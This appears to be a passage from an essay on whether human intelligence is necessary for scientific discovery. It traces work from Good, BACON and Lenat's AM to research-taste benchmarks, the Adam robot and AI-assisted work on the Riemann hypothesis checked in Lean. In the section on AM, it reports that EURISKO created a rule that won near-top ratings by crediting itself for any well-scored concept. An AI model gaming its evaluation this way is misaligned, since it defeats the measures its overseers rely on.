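Good had sketched a more practical version in 1962. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. In this version, people still pose the problem. Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine covered all intellectual activities, so if framing problems is one of them, the machine could do it without people. But this builds the disputed ability into the definition, which doesn't show that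 such a machine is possible.

Good's dates were wrong, as were early predictions of when machines would replace horses. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his later view that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. These errors count against his forecasting more than his argument, which is about what would follow once the machine existed.

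In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) separates three premises in the argument. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as people, the extension premise is that this will soon lead to AI more intelligent than anyone, and the amplification premise is that AI will then soon become far more intelligent still. Each holds only if nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research are relevant to the second and third premises. But refuting structural necessity requires only a weak form of the equivalence premise, that a machine with our abilities *could* exist.

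Chalmers supports equivalence, the claim that machines can match human intelligence, by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave intelligently. If he is right, intelligence does not require a biological brain. Someone who thinks human intelligence is necessary for progress could still say that a simulated human brain is a human mind in another form, not a substitute for one. To answer this objection, one would have to argue that a machine could have the same abilities without being a copy of a brain.

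Anyone defending the view that human intelligence is necessary needs a reason why only a human mind could ever frame a problem, and the history of tools cannot provide one. An editor's note to Good's 1962 essay hints at a possible reason, that scientists may get clues from experiences "not translatable into machine language". The note claims only that this might give people an advantage in some very difficult fields, so the defender would have to show that such experiences are indispensable and that no machine could have anything equivalent.

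To argue from history to an intelligence explosion, Good's supporters have to add that a machine can have the intelligence that produced past tools, and that intelligence is enough to produce new ones. Past inventors also had materials, earlier designs and a reason to want the result. Newcomen, for example, wanted to drain flooded mines and was helped by an accidental leak in his cylinder. Good considered the objection that machines could not be properly motivated because they feel no pleasure or pain. His counterexample was a homing missile, which behaves as if it were motivated, but people choose the missile's target.

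The view that human intelligence has been only historically central requires much less than Good's. Even if the first machine to frame its own problems did not arrive for 500 years, worked no faster than a human laboratory and never designed anything better than itself, human intelligence would still not have been structurally necessary.

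## Choosing problems and forming concepts

Since the 1970s, researchers have written programs meant to make discoveries. If one of these programs had framed a scientific problem by itself, it would have refuted the claim that human intelligence is structurally necessary. Much of the debate about them has therefore been about how much the researchers had decided before running them.

### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

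In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI, called a problem well structured if there is a definite test for a solution, a way to describe every position one might reach on the way, and a known set of moves between them. Multiplying 17 by 24 meets these conditions, but designing a house does not, because the client's wishes are vague, nobody can list all possible houses, and there is no agreed test for the right one.

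Simon thought that an architect handles a design problem one part at a time. Thinking about the heating brings its requirements to mind, which makes the heating a fairly well-structured problem, and solving it raises new requirements for the walls. He concluded that there is no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that people need no special kind of thinking for ill-structured ones.

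Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, draw a different lesson from Simon's distinction. They accept that language models are getting better at well-structured tasks. But they argue that breakthroughs tend to come when someone recognises that existing frameworks can't accommodate some phenomenon, and that experienced researchers often find AI weak at this. They leave open whether it will stay weak. If Simon was right that framing a problem takes the same kind of work as solving one, there is no reason in principle why a machine that can solve problems couldn't also frame them.

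### BACON and Kepler's third law

Simon and his colleagues tried to show this with BACON, a series of programs that Patrick Langley began in the late 1970s. BACON searched tables of numbers for laws, using a few rules of thumb. If a quantity stayed constant, BACON proposed a law. If two quantities rose together, it calculated their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it calculated their product.

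Johannes Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun, *D*, to the time it takes to orbit it, *P*. The table gives *D* in units of the Earth's distance and *P* in years.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program divides one by the other. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so it multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies those and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's law. The last column is not constant before rounding (Mercury's value is 0.998), so someone also has to tell the program how much variation to ignore.

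Ross King, who later built laboratory robots that choose their own experiments, thinks BACON was important because it explained part of the discovery process, not because it rediscovered old laws. He writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) that BACON showed that explicit steps a machine can perform are enough to form mathematical laws, at least in restricted domains.

In 1988 the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi objected that the researchers who built BACON had already done the creative part. They knew there was a problem worth solving and which variables were relevant, and they gave the program clean data on only those variables. He had reason to emphasise this from an earlier study with Jacob Getzels, in which art students chose objects and arranged them for a still life. Students who explored more before settling on what to draw produced work that judges found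 more original, and they tended to have more successful careers.

Kepler's own history supports the objection, because nobody gave him two columns of numbers and told him that a simple law connected them. He was looking for a relation between the planets' distances and periods in 1596 and didn't find the right one until 1618. In the meantime he tried to explain the distances by nesting regular solids inside one another, and the planets' speeds by musical harmonies.

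Simon replied that finding a problem is a form of problem solving, which programs could also model. In a laboratory experiment published in 1990, he and Yulin Qin gave 14 people the planetary data without saying what the numbers were. Four of them found Kepler's law, using rules of thumb much like BACON's. Simon and Qin saw no sign of any special creative process. But the result also supports Csikszentmihalyi, because if ordinary graduates can find the law once they have the two columns, most of Kepler's achievement must have been in arriving at those columns.

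One can extend BACON's search to include the choice of variables. Ten measured quantities form 45 pairs, which a computer can easily try. This makes the search longer without changing its nature, as Simon would have expected. It doesn't explain how the ten quantities got onto the list, or why anyone should keep looking for 22 years. The Ruffian, a newsletter, suggests that great scientists' deep convictions work like rules for searching, and mentions Kepler's Neoplatonic belief that the Sun must be central. On that view, BACON lacked an additional rule about where to look. A program could follow a rule like Kepler's without holding the religious and philosophical beliefs it came from.

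### A dispute about sociology

The philosopher Peter Slezak used BACON to argue against the Strong Programme, a school in the sociology of science that began in Edinburgh. The school holds that social causes help to explain what scientists believe, including their true beliefs. Slezak argued in *Social Studies of Science* in 1989 that discovery programs refute this, because a computer has no class interests, rivals or career and can still arrive at Kepler's law.

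In the same journal, the sociologist Harry Collins replied that people were still doing the social part of the work. They had decided which observations to trust and how much error to ignore, and they recognised the result as a law of nature. He argued that a machine would have to take part in scientists' society to make discoveries the way they do, and that BACON did not.

Slezak is right that no social influence needs to act on the arithmetic that leads from the table to the law. Collins is also right that the table came out of a long history of astronomers deciding what to measure, so BACON cannot refute the claim that society shapes which questions scientists ask. But Collins's reply does not establish structural necessity, because it concerns what people did for this program and leaves open whether a machine could learn to prepare its own data.

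### A program without a set problem

Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician (AM), finished in 1976, is a better test of Simon's reply because Lenat gave it no particular problem to solve. It started with about 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 rules for modifying concepts and judging how interesting the results were. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored them by these rules and did the most promising one next.

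One rule was to look at the extreme cases of any interesting operation. Once AM had an operation that lists a number's divisors, this rule led it to numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor. The numbers with exactly two are the primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on), and those with three are the squares of primes. AM then conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Unlike someone adding down Babbage's column of *x*² + *x* + 41, AM had a reason to single out primes, though that reason came from a rule Lenat had written.

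In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed much of AM's success to its programming language, Lisp. AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts by altering the code. For example, a Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by checking that their first items match and then doing the same for the rest. Deleting the check on the items leaves a test of whether the lists are equally long, which is close to the idea of number. Lisp suits mathematics so well that small random changes to short programs often produce something a mathematician would recognise, whereas the same changes in a less suitable language would mostly produce nonsense.

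Lenat also contributed by interpreting the output. He could name a concept while the program ran, and when he called a class of equal-length lists a "number", he knew what arithmetic could do with it, while AM had only the code. In a 1984 critique, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna also found that the published description did not always match the program, which makes it hard to say how much AM had found unaided.

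AM eventually stopped producing good ideas because its rules had been written for sets and worked less well for the numbers it had moved on to. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also change its own rules. One rule it created soon earned nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the discoverers of any concept that had scored well. The rule exploited a flaw in Lenat's measure of worth, and Lenat had to recognize that this was not a discovery. King writes that these programs addressed the still unresolved challenge of how a machine can change its own language of description and invent concepts that its designers did not specify.

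### Easy and hard problems

Ruairidh Battleday and Samuel Gershman made a similar distinction for modern AI in *Artificial intelligence for science: The easy and hard problems* (2024). The "easy" problem, which may still be very difficult, is to find the best solution to a question someone has already defined. The "hard" problem is to come up with the question. Aguilar and Aguirre (2025), in *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, explain that on this account a new question requires specifying which phenomena a theory should cover and which conditions it must satisfy. Taste and style affect both, so Battleday and Gershman recommend starting from studies of how scientists think.

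They found only one existing system, the AI Scientist, that attempted the hard problem without drawing on such studies. It used a language model to generate and test research ideas in machine learning. Its ideas often came from splitting a variable in two or adding a component to a model. AM had made its concepts in much the same way, by altering working code.

Aguilar and Aguirre try to make part of the hard problem precise. Physicists around 1900 generally assumed that time passes at the same rate for everyone, which implied that the measured speed of light should depend on the observer's motion. Einstein instead assumed that the speed of light is constant, and concluded that time does not pass at the same rate for everyone. Aguilar and Aguirre call this an assumption–conclusion switch. They state it as formal rules and model it as a search for a program that satisfies given constraints.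 So even a change in the concept of time can be written down as a series of definite steps. But Csikszentmihalyi's objection to BACON applies here too, because they took the rules from a reconstruction of what Einstein did, and in 1905 nobody knew that the assumption about time was the one to give up.

### Questions from before 2021

Another approach is to have a program generate questions from old papers and compare them with what scientists did later. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) did this for the atmospheres of planets around other stars. A language model extracted 353 claims from 100 of the 2,512 pre-2021 papers in the collection. The program then compared claims from different papers about the same planet and topic, and found 161 pairs that might conflict.

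A human expert reviewed the top 16 pairs and found only one real contradiction. One team had measured winds of about 8 kilometres per second on the planet HD 189733 b, and another had measured about 1.7. Most of the other pairs supported or complemented each other. The program turned the confirmed conflict and some weaker signals, such as conclusions based on a single dataset, into 11 draft questions. The expert merged two of these and rewrote three.

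A language model then compared the resulting ten questions with 1,891 papers from 2021 to 2026. It classified two as answered by later research, seven as partly addressed, and one as still open, although scientists had asked that one independently. The most impressive case concerned a 2017 finding that the planet HD 209458 b had surprisingly little water vapour. The program's question was whether the shortage was real or a product of the method of analysis. In 2025, new analyses found a normal amount of water.

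None of the ten questions went ignored, but this result is less impressive than it sounds. Mao points out that the questions concerned planets astronomers already observed intensively, that the searches for later papers targeted those same planets, and that the questions were not compared with ones chosen in a simpler way. The cutoff also applied only to the papers in the collection, and the language model that extracted the claims and scored the questions was probably trained on text written after 2020. One of the ten questions was whether the James Webb Space Telescope has confirmed predictions made before its launch in December 2021. The expert had reworded that question for the historical test.

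Still, the program picked out a published conclusion that later turned out to be wrong, which is part of finding problems. People chose the field and the kinds of conflict to look for, and they judged that 15 of the 16 apparent contradictions were not real. Without that judgement, most of the problems the program gave astronomers would have been disagreements that did not exist.

### Measuring research taste

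Scientists often call the ability to choose good problems and approaches "taste". It is hard to measure, because the only standard is usually other scientists' opinion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. The researchers scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would prefer the higher-scoring proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so 60 per cent of the time.

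Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the model did at most slightly better than chance. Sixty per cent of 92 is about 55, and if 20 models were all guessing independently, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one would get 55 or more right. Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at working independently on other tasks. This kind of judgement therefore does not seem to come automatically with other abilities.

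Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 77 per cent after they had talked and Baig and colleagues had kept only the clearest cases. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. So individual experts are not very reliable judges of proposals either, at least when they judge quickly and alone.

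Models do much better once someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The models designed experiments, a separate program ran them, and the models decided what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing (a 2.3-fold advantage, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37). Sherburn's definition of taste includes choosing interesting problems, but the experiment doesn't test this.

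A single test in political science found the same contrast. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Most political scientists would also fail to meet this standard. But since the same person set it for both tasks, the difference in the models' results is informative.

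In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed six language models the literature of four fields up to 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with what the same fields published in 2026, rather than asking human judges to rate them. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on the concrete approaches. This shows that they do not yet choose as human researchers do, but not whether they choose worse, because a brilliant proposal that nobody in the field thought of would score badly.

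Researchers who use AI report a similar division of labour. The historian Benjamin Breen finds in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026) that models do best when experts have already identified the problems and answers can be clearly proved or disproved. Jedlička writes in *Quo Vadis?* (2026) that in some settings the scientist's part can shrink largely to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Although defining the objective is a small part of the labour, it is the part this argument mostly concerns.

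### Relativity from old books

Several people have proposed a more dramatic test, in which a model is trained only on what people knew before a great discovery to see whether it makes the discovery. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, suggest testing whether a model trained on knowledge from before 1905 can discover special relativity. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested using a 1911 cutoff to test for general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

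Nobody appears to have run either test in full. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, came closest by training a model on text from before 1900. The newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported the results, drawing on *Nature* (Zhang, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, 2026). Hla described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and asked the model to explain them. It once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it did not develop the idea, and most of its answers only imitated the style of old physics books.

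This failure is weak evidence about what machines can do. Hla's model was tiny by the standards of 2026, with about 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It was also trained on about 22 billion tokens, or fragments of words, whereas leading models are trained on trillions. A model that small would probably struggle with undergraduate physics even if it were trained on modern textbooks.

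Keeping later material out of a larger model's training text would be difficult. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on text dated before 1931, and presents it as free of later knowledge by construction. According to Zhang, however, the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because some documents had the wrong dates.

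Success would also be hard to interpret. Hla's prompts included the thought experiment about a person in a falling lift that led Einstein towards general relativity, and anyone who describes that lift has already done some of the framing. Panchekha argues more generally that scientists of the time could not have written a comprehensible prompt that would lead a model to a discovery like relativity. Benrimoh and colleagues propose giving the model the fundamental problems that led to the breakthrough and asking it to solve them. To test problem-finding, one would instead have to give the model everything known in 1905, from plant breeding to the spectrum of hot bodies, and ask what was worth working on.

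### Directions that people overlook

These tests all take human choices as the standard, and human choices can be poor. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists, including Michelson, kept the ether and looked for reasons its effects were hidden. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shorten in the direction they move, by just enough to cancel the expected signal. Physicists had the result for 18 years before Einstein dropped the ether, and the main obstacle was how they had framed the question.

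Sometimes nobody asks a question because its parts lie in different fields. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while another linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers go cold and numb. No paper had suggested treating Raynaud's syndrome with fish oil. A small clinical trial later found that it helped some patients. Although a human made this search, it is easy to mechanise. A program can look for two topics that are each linked to a third but have never appeared together. King says such links stay hidden because no human can read and combine all the relevant papers.

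Alejandro Artiles and colleagues go further in *Alien Science* (2026). They break machine-learning papers down into small ideas and train one model to judge whether a set of ideas makes a coherent project. Another model estimates how likely researchers in the field would be to propose it, given their previous work. Their program then looks for coherent projects that hardly anyone would propose. If many of these are good, the way humans frame problems limits progress as well as contributing to it. That remains very uncertain, because a coherent project can still be pointless, and researchers would have to carry out a fair number of these projects to find out how many are worthwhile.

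Machines trained on human papers are likely to share many of people's blind spots, and may add some of their own. Ting and colleagues warn that when AI makes some kinds of project very cheap, a field may drift towards those projects without anyone deciding that they matter. Even so, people's neglect of good questions weakens the case that human intelligence is necessary. If only human framing could point research in the right direction, it should be hard for a mechanical search to find good directions that people had missed, yet Swanson found one with a very simple method.

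### Whether the gap is one of kind

Some researchers believe that current AI lacks an essential ability. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule from many cases, and abduction invents a hypothesis that would explain something puzzling. Einstein had too few observations to find general relativity by induction, and he could not deduce its axioms, since deduction starts from axioms. He must therefore have used abduction, and Zahavy considers language models "structurally incapable" of the leap it requires. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, similarly objects that these models recombine what they have learned, whereas relativity required physicists to abandon existing concepts.

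Even if Zahavy's claim is true, it shows at most that language models can't make the leap. He proposes to fill the gap with models that can simulate the physical world consistently, so he evidently thinks another kind of machine could. Human intelligence is structurally necessary only if nothing nonhuman could make the leap.

Abandoning a concept is probably not the hard part either. If someone writes down 20 assumptions of a theory, there are 20 ways to drop one and 190 ways to drop two, and a computer can work through the consequences. Einstein's achievement was to see which assumption to drop and to take the result seriously. Language models can also produce modest new concepts. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Zhang reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress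 because the model had introduced small new abstractions, although it was still combining ideas from the existing literature.

Mullainathan's own work shows how far machines still have to go. He and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. It learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. BACON had found a true law with a handful of rules because its designers had programmed it to look for a simple relationship that held for every planet. The newer model had far more data but was not given that instruction.

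Most of this evidence suggests that machines are weaker at judging ideas than at producing them. AM could generate concepts indefinitely but relied entirely on Lenat's rules to identify the interesting ones. Mao's program found 161 possible conflicts but needed an expert to pick out a real one, and the models in Hall and Myers's test were better at designing a study than at choosing its question. According to Lovelace, the Analytical Engine would have had the same weakness.

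Judgement of this sort looks more like a skill than a separate faculty. Experts have it to different degrees, improve it through discussion, and acquire it over years of seeing which projects work out. Machines have learned to design experiments well in fields where each experiment soon produces a score. Choosing a problem produces a score much later, if at all, which would make it slow for any person or machine to learn. The gap between humans and machines is therefore more likely a difference in current skill than in kind. But some leading models did poorly on TASTE, so nobody can yet show steady progress in closing the gap.

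Kepler published his third law in 1619, but its full importance became clear only in 1687, when Newton used it to support his theory of gravity. No one training a machine can wait 68 years to find out whether it chose a good problem. However, the scientific literature already records how many old questions turned out, and a machine could learn from those outcomes much faster than the scientists who had to wait for them.

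## Finding and checking answers

Machines already do far more to find and check answers than to choose problems, but their share of the work varies a good deal from case to case. To compare cases, one has to know who chose the problem, supplied the method, and searched for the answer, and who or what checked the result.

### A robot that studied yeast

People had to prepare BACON's tables of numbers, but Adam, a laboratory robot, made its own measurements. *The Automation of Science* (2009) describes Adam, which Ross King and his colleagues built at Aberystwyth in Wales. Many people regard Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself.

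Adam studied baker's yeast. Biochemists knew that certain chemical reactions take place in yeast cells, each with the help of an enzyme, but for some of these enzymes nobody knew which gene held the instructions. Adam worked on such cases in a loop:

1. It picked a reaction with no known gene from its model of yeast chemistry.
2. It looked up genes that do the same job in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar ones. Each match gave it a hypothesis.
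3. It worked out a test. If the hypothesis was right, yeast without that gene should respond differently to certain nutrients.
4. It took a strain lacking the gene from a freezer, grew it with and without the nutrients, and measured the growth.
5. It compared the growth curves statistically, accepted or rejected the hypothesis, and chose further experiments.

Adam could start more than 1,000 experiments a day and needed a technician only to restock supplies and remove waste. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve that had no earlier support passed the usual statistical test, which a false hypothesis has a one in 20 chance of passing. If all 20 had been false, about one would have passed by luck, so most of the 12 were probably right. King's team confirmed some of the conclusions by hand. Older papers already contained good evidence for six of the 20, but Adam had treated these six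 as unknown because its database was incomplete.

Adam's builders chose yeast, wrote the model of its chemistry and decided to measure growth, all in advance. Every hypothesis had the same form, that a particular gene makes a particular enzyme. Adam could reject such a hypothesis, but it could not reject growth as a measure or the way the model divided up the cell. Collins had objected that people did BACON's observing for it. Adam did much of its own observing, but people had already decided what kind of observations it would make.

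### "Take a real stab"

Seventeen years later, the instructions could be much shorter. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros that matter for this lie on one vertical line. Nobody could prove it for all of them, so number theorists tried to prove it for as large a share as they could. Norman Levinson reached a third in 1974 and Brian Conrey two-fifths in 1989. By the summer of 2026 the record was only 41.6 per cent.

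In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its model Claude had raised the figure to 67.2 per cent. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which were further copies of Claude working on parts of the job. They ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's arguments. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, or very roughly 23 million words.

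Claude found the new bound during a failed attempt to prove the hypothesis, drawing on a good deal of earlier work. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are distributed along the line, but he had to assume that the hypothesis was true. Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, found ways to use the techniques without that assumption. Claude combined their results with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Claude put the zeros on and off the line into a single algebraic expression, a quadratic form, and then used an inequality to find a lower bound on its size.

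By the simplest inequality of this type, a set of numbers that adds up to *S*, and whose squares add up to *Q*, must contain at least *S*²/*Q* numbers. For example, if the numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, there must be at least five of them, whatever the individual numbers are. Claude found that it could bound a count in the same way, from two totals that number theorists already knew how to calculate. According to Anthropic, the unusual step was to keep both kinds of zeros in the expression at once.

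Claude did the first round of checking as well. Its subagents looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and went through 54 papers to see whether anyone had found it before. Claude also recommended that a human number theorist look at the work. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, did so, as did Conrey and Goldston, who had both worked on the problem. Meanwhile, Claude and another Anthropic employee turned the argument into a formal proof, which a program can check step by step. Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me* reports that Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine later confirmed the result by a different and more intuitive route and went beyond it. His work is better evidence of the result's value than refereeing, because it shows that an expert found something in the result to build on.

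### The Riemann hypothesis

When the August result came out, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a proof than it had been a week earlier. Tao had recently speculated that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050. Alpöge announced one on 20 November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that the proof's 17 million lines of Lean code are probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

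In a short statement, Alpöge traces the argument to a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which concerns the number of solutions an equation has over a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting each zero as many times as it repeats. If each solution is a tenfold zero, there can be at most 100 solutions. Doing anything similar with the ordinary primes is hard because mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

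The proof gets round this by imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, a standard way to turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed using √*X* lifts for a sum over the primes up to *X*, so a sum up to a million would need about 1,000 lifts. Alpöge said this was the suggestion that would astonish other mathematicians, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the chain as the decisive idea.

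But Alpöge did more than ask. *Re* (Borretti, 2026) quotes him as saying that since his student days he had secretly planned to work on this problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of the last stage. He had seen how two quite different ideas combined in a simpler "toy setting", and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the full problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". His timeline runs from an OpenAI announcement about Stepanov determinants on 6 October to 16 November. One of the two ideas was new, so part of the inspiration probably came from another company's model.

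The division of credit rests on Alpöge's word. He works for the company that makes Claude, and the company went public the day before the announcement, which could have led him to give the model too much credit. He rejects the cynical reading of the timing. But mathematicians also have strong reasons to claim a result like this for themselves, and his admission that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument fits his description of being left behind. Some other details in the statement were not serious. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he gave the length of a written version as over 250,000 pages and later called the figure a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages.

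It is unclear whether Claude would have found the proof without Alpöge. In August, a version of Claude worked on the same hypothesis with encouragement from someone who knew no number theory, and it failed. In November, with an expert choosing the direction, Claude succeeded. This suggests that the guidance mattered, but the attempts differed in other ways. The model may have been stronger by November, the work lasted weeks instead of days, and there was a new idea to use. The proper comparison would be to repeat the November attempt with the same model but without Alpöge, and nobody has done this.

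### What Lean certifies

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one checking program checked the whole proof in three and a quarter minutes. A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 24 years to read it.

A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if one of a fixed set of logical rules allows it. If the kernel accepts every step, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or whether they understood it. But the kernel checks only the statement in the file, so people have to decide whether that statement expresses what they meant.

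Klowden and Tao illustrate the problem with Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. In Lean the natural numbers start at 0, so if someone states the theorem for natural numbers and forgets to require that they be positive, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample. A program could then "disprove" the theorem in one line, and the kernel would correctly accept the disproof, because the statement as typed is false. A mistake can also make a hard theorem trivial. If the conditions contradict one another, no numbers satisfy them, and any claim about "all such numbers" is true.

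The Riemann hypothesis needs similar care. In Lean, the hypothesis is that for every complex number *s* with ζ(*s*) = 0, other than 1 and the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of *s* is 1/2. Without the exception for the negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2. The wording came from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, where specialists had already examined it, and not from Alpöge or Claude.

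The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within a day of its release, on four grounds. Experts had vetted the statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools had compared the theorem proved in the code with the statement in Mathlib, in case a file had redefined the zeta function without anyone noticing. Lean's kernel and several checkers written in other programming languages had accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that, given the usual axioms of set theory, they cannot accept a false proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians normally take months to verify a result of this importance.

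Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as did Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo. Claude had also helped to find the proof, but the verdicts came from the checkers, which are ordinary programs that give the same answer whoever runs them. Other people obtained the same exported proof independently. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, adds a check of a rewritten version that appeared on 25 November and has only about 76,000 lines in its most compact form. All six kernels he ran accepted it after five hours.

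Lean also doesn't certify a written argument that comes with the code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who show that the Lean proof OpenAI published with its Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. The theorem stands because Lean checked it, but nobody has formally checked the argument in the paper. With the claimed Riemann proof, this question could not arise at first because there was no written proof to compare with the code.

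Until recently few proofs were checked this way, because people had to write the formal version themselves. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took 20 years of human work and some 500,000 lines. In 2026 Klowden and Tao still estimated that formalising a proof took five to ten times as long as writing it. By September, Claude had formalised Fermat's last theorem in 13 million lines and 11 days. Anthropic says that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal. Andrew Wiles had completed his proof of the theorem in the 1990s, so Claude was not discovering anything new. But a task that had taken a team years now required a person only to state the theorem correctly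 in a line of Lean.

That line is short partly because it relies on definitions already in Mathlib. Mathlib has more than 100,000 definitions, by over 700 contributors, and a statement about the zeta function uses those for complex numbers, infinite sums and much else. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, announced a public registry of Lean proofs because outsiders find it hard to tell whether a collection of files proves what its description claims. Part of that check is whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one, which the kernel cannot determine.

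A machine can find errors in human work in the same way. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About 90 people and their coding agents put it into Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis. Experienced mathematicians usually judge a long proof first by what Klowden and Tao call its "smell", which includes whether it has a clear strategy. A good strategy makes local errors easier to repair, but in November the proof that people could read had a fatal gap, and nobody had read the correct one.

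### The other results of 2026

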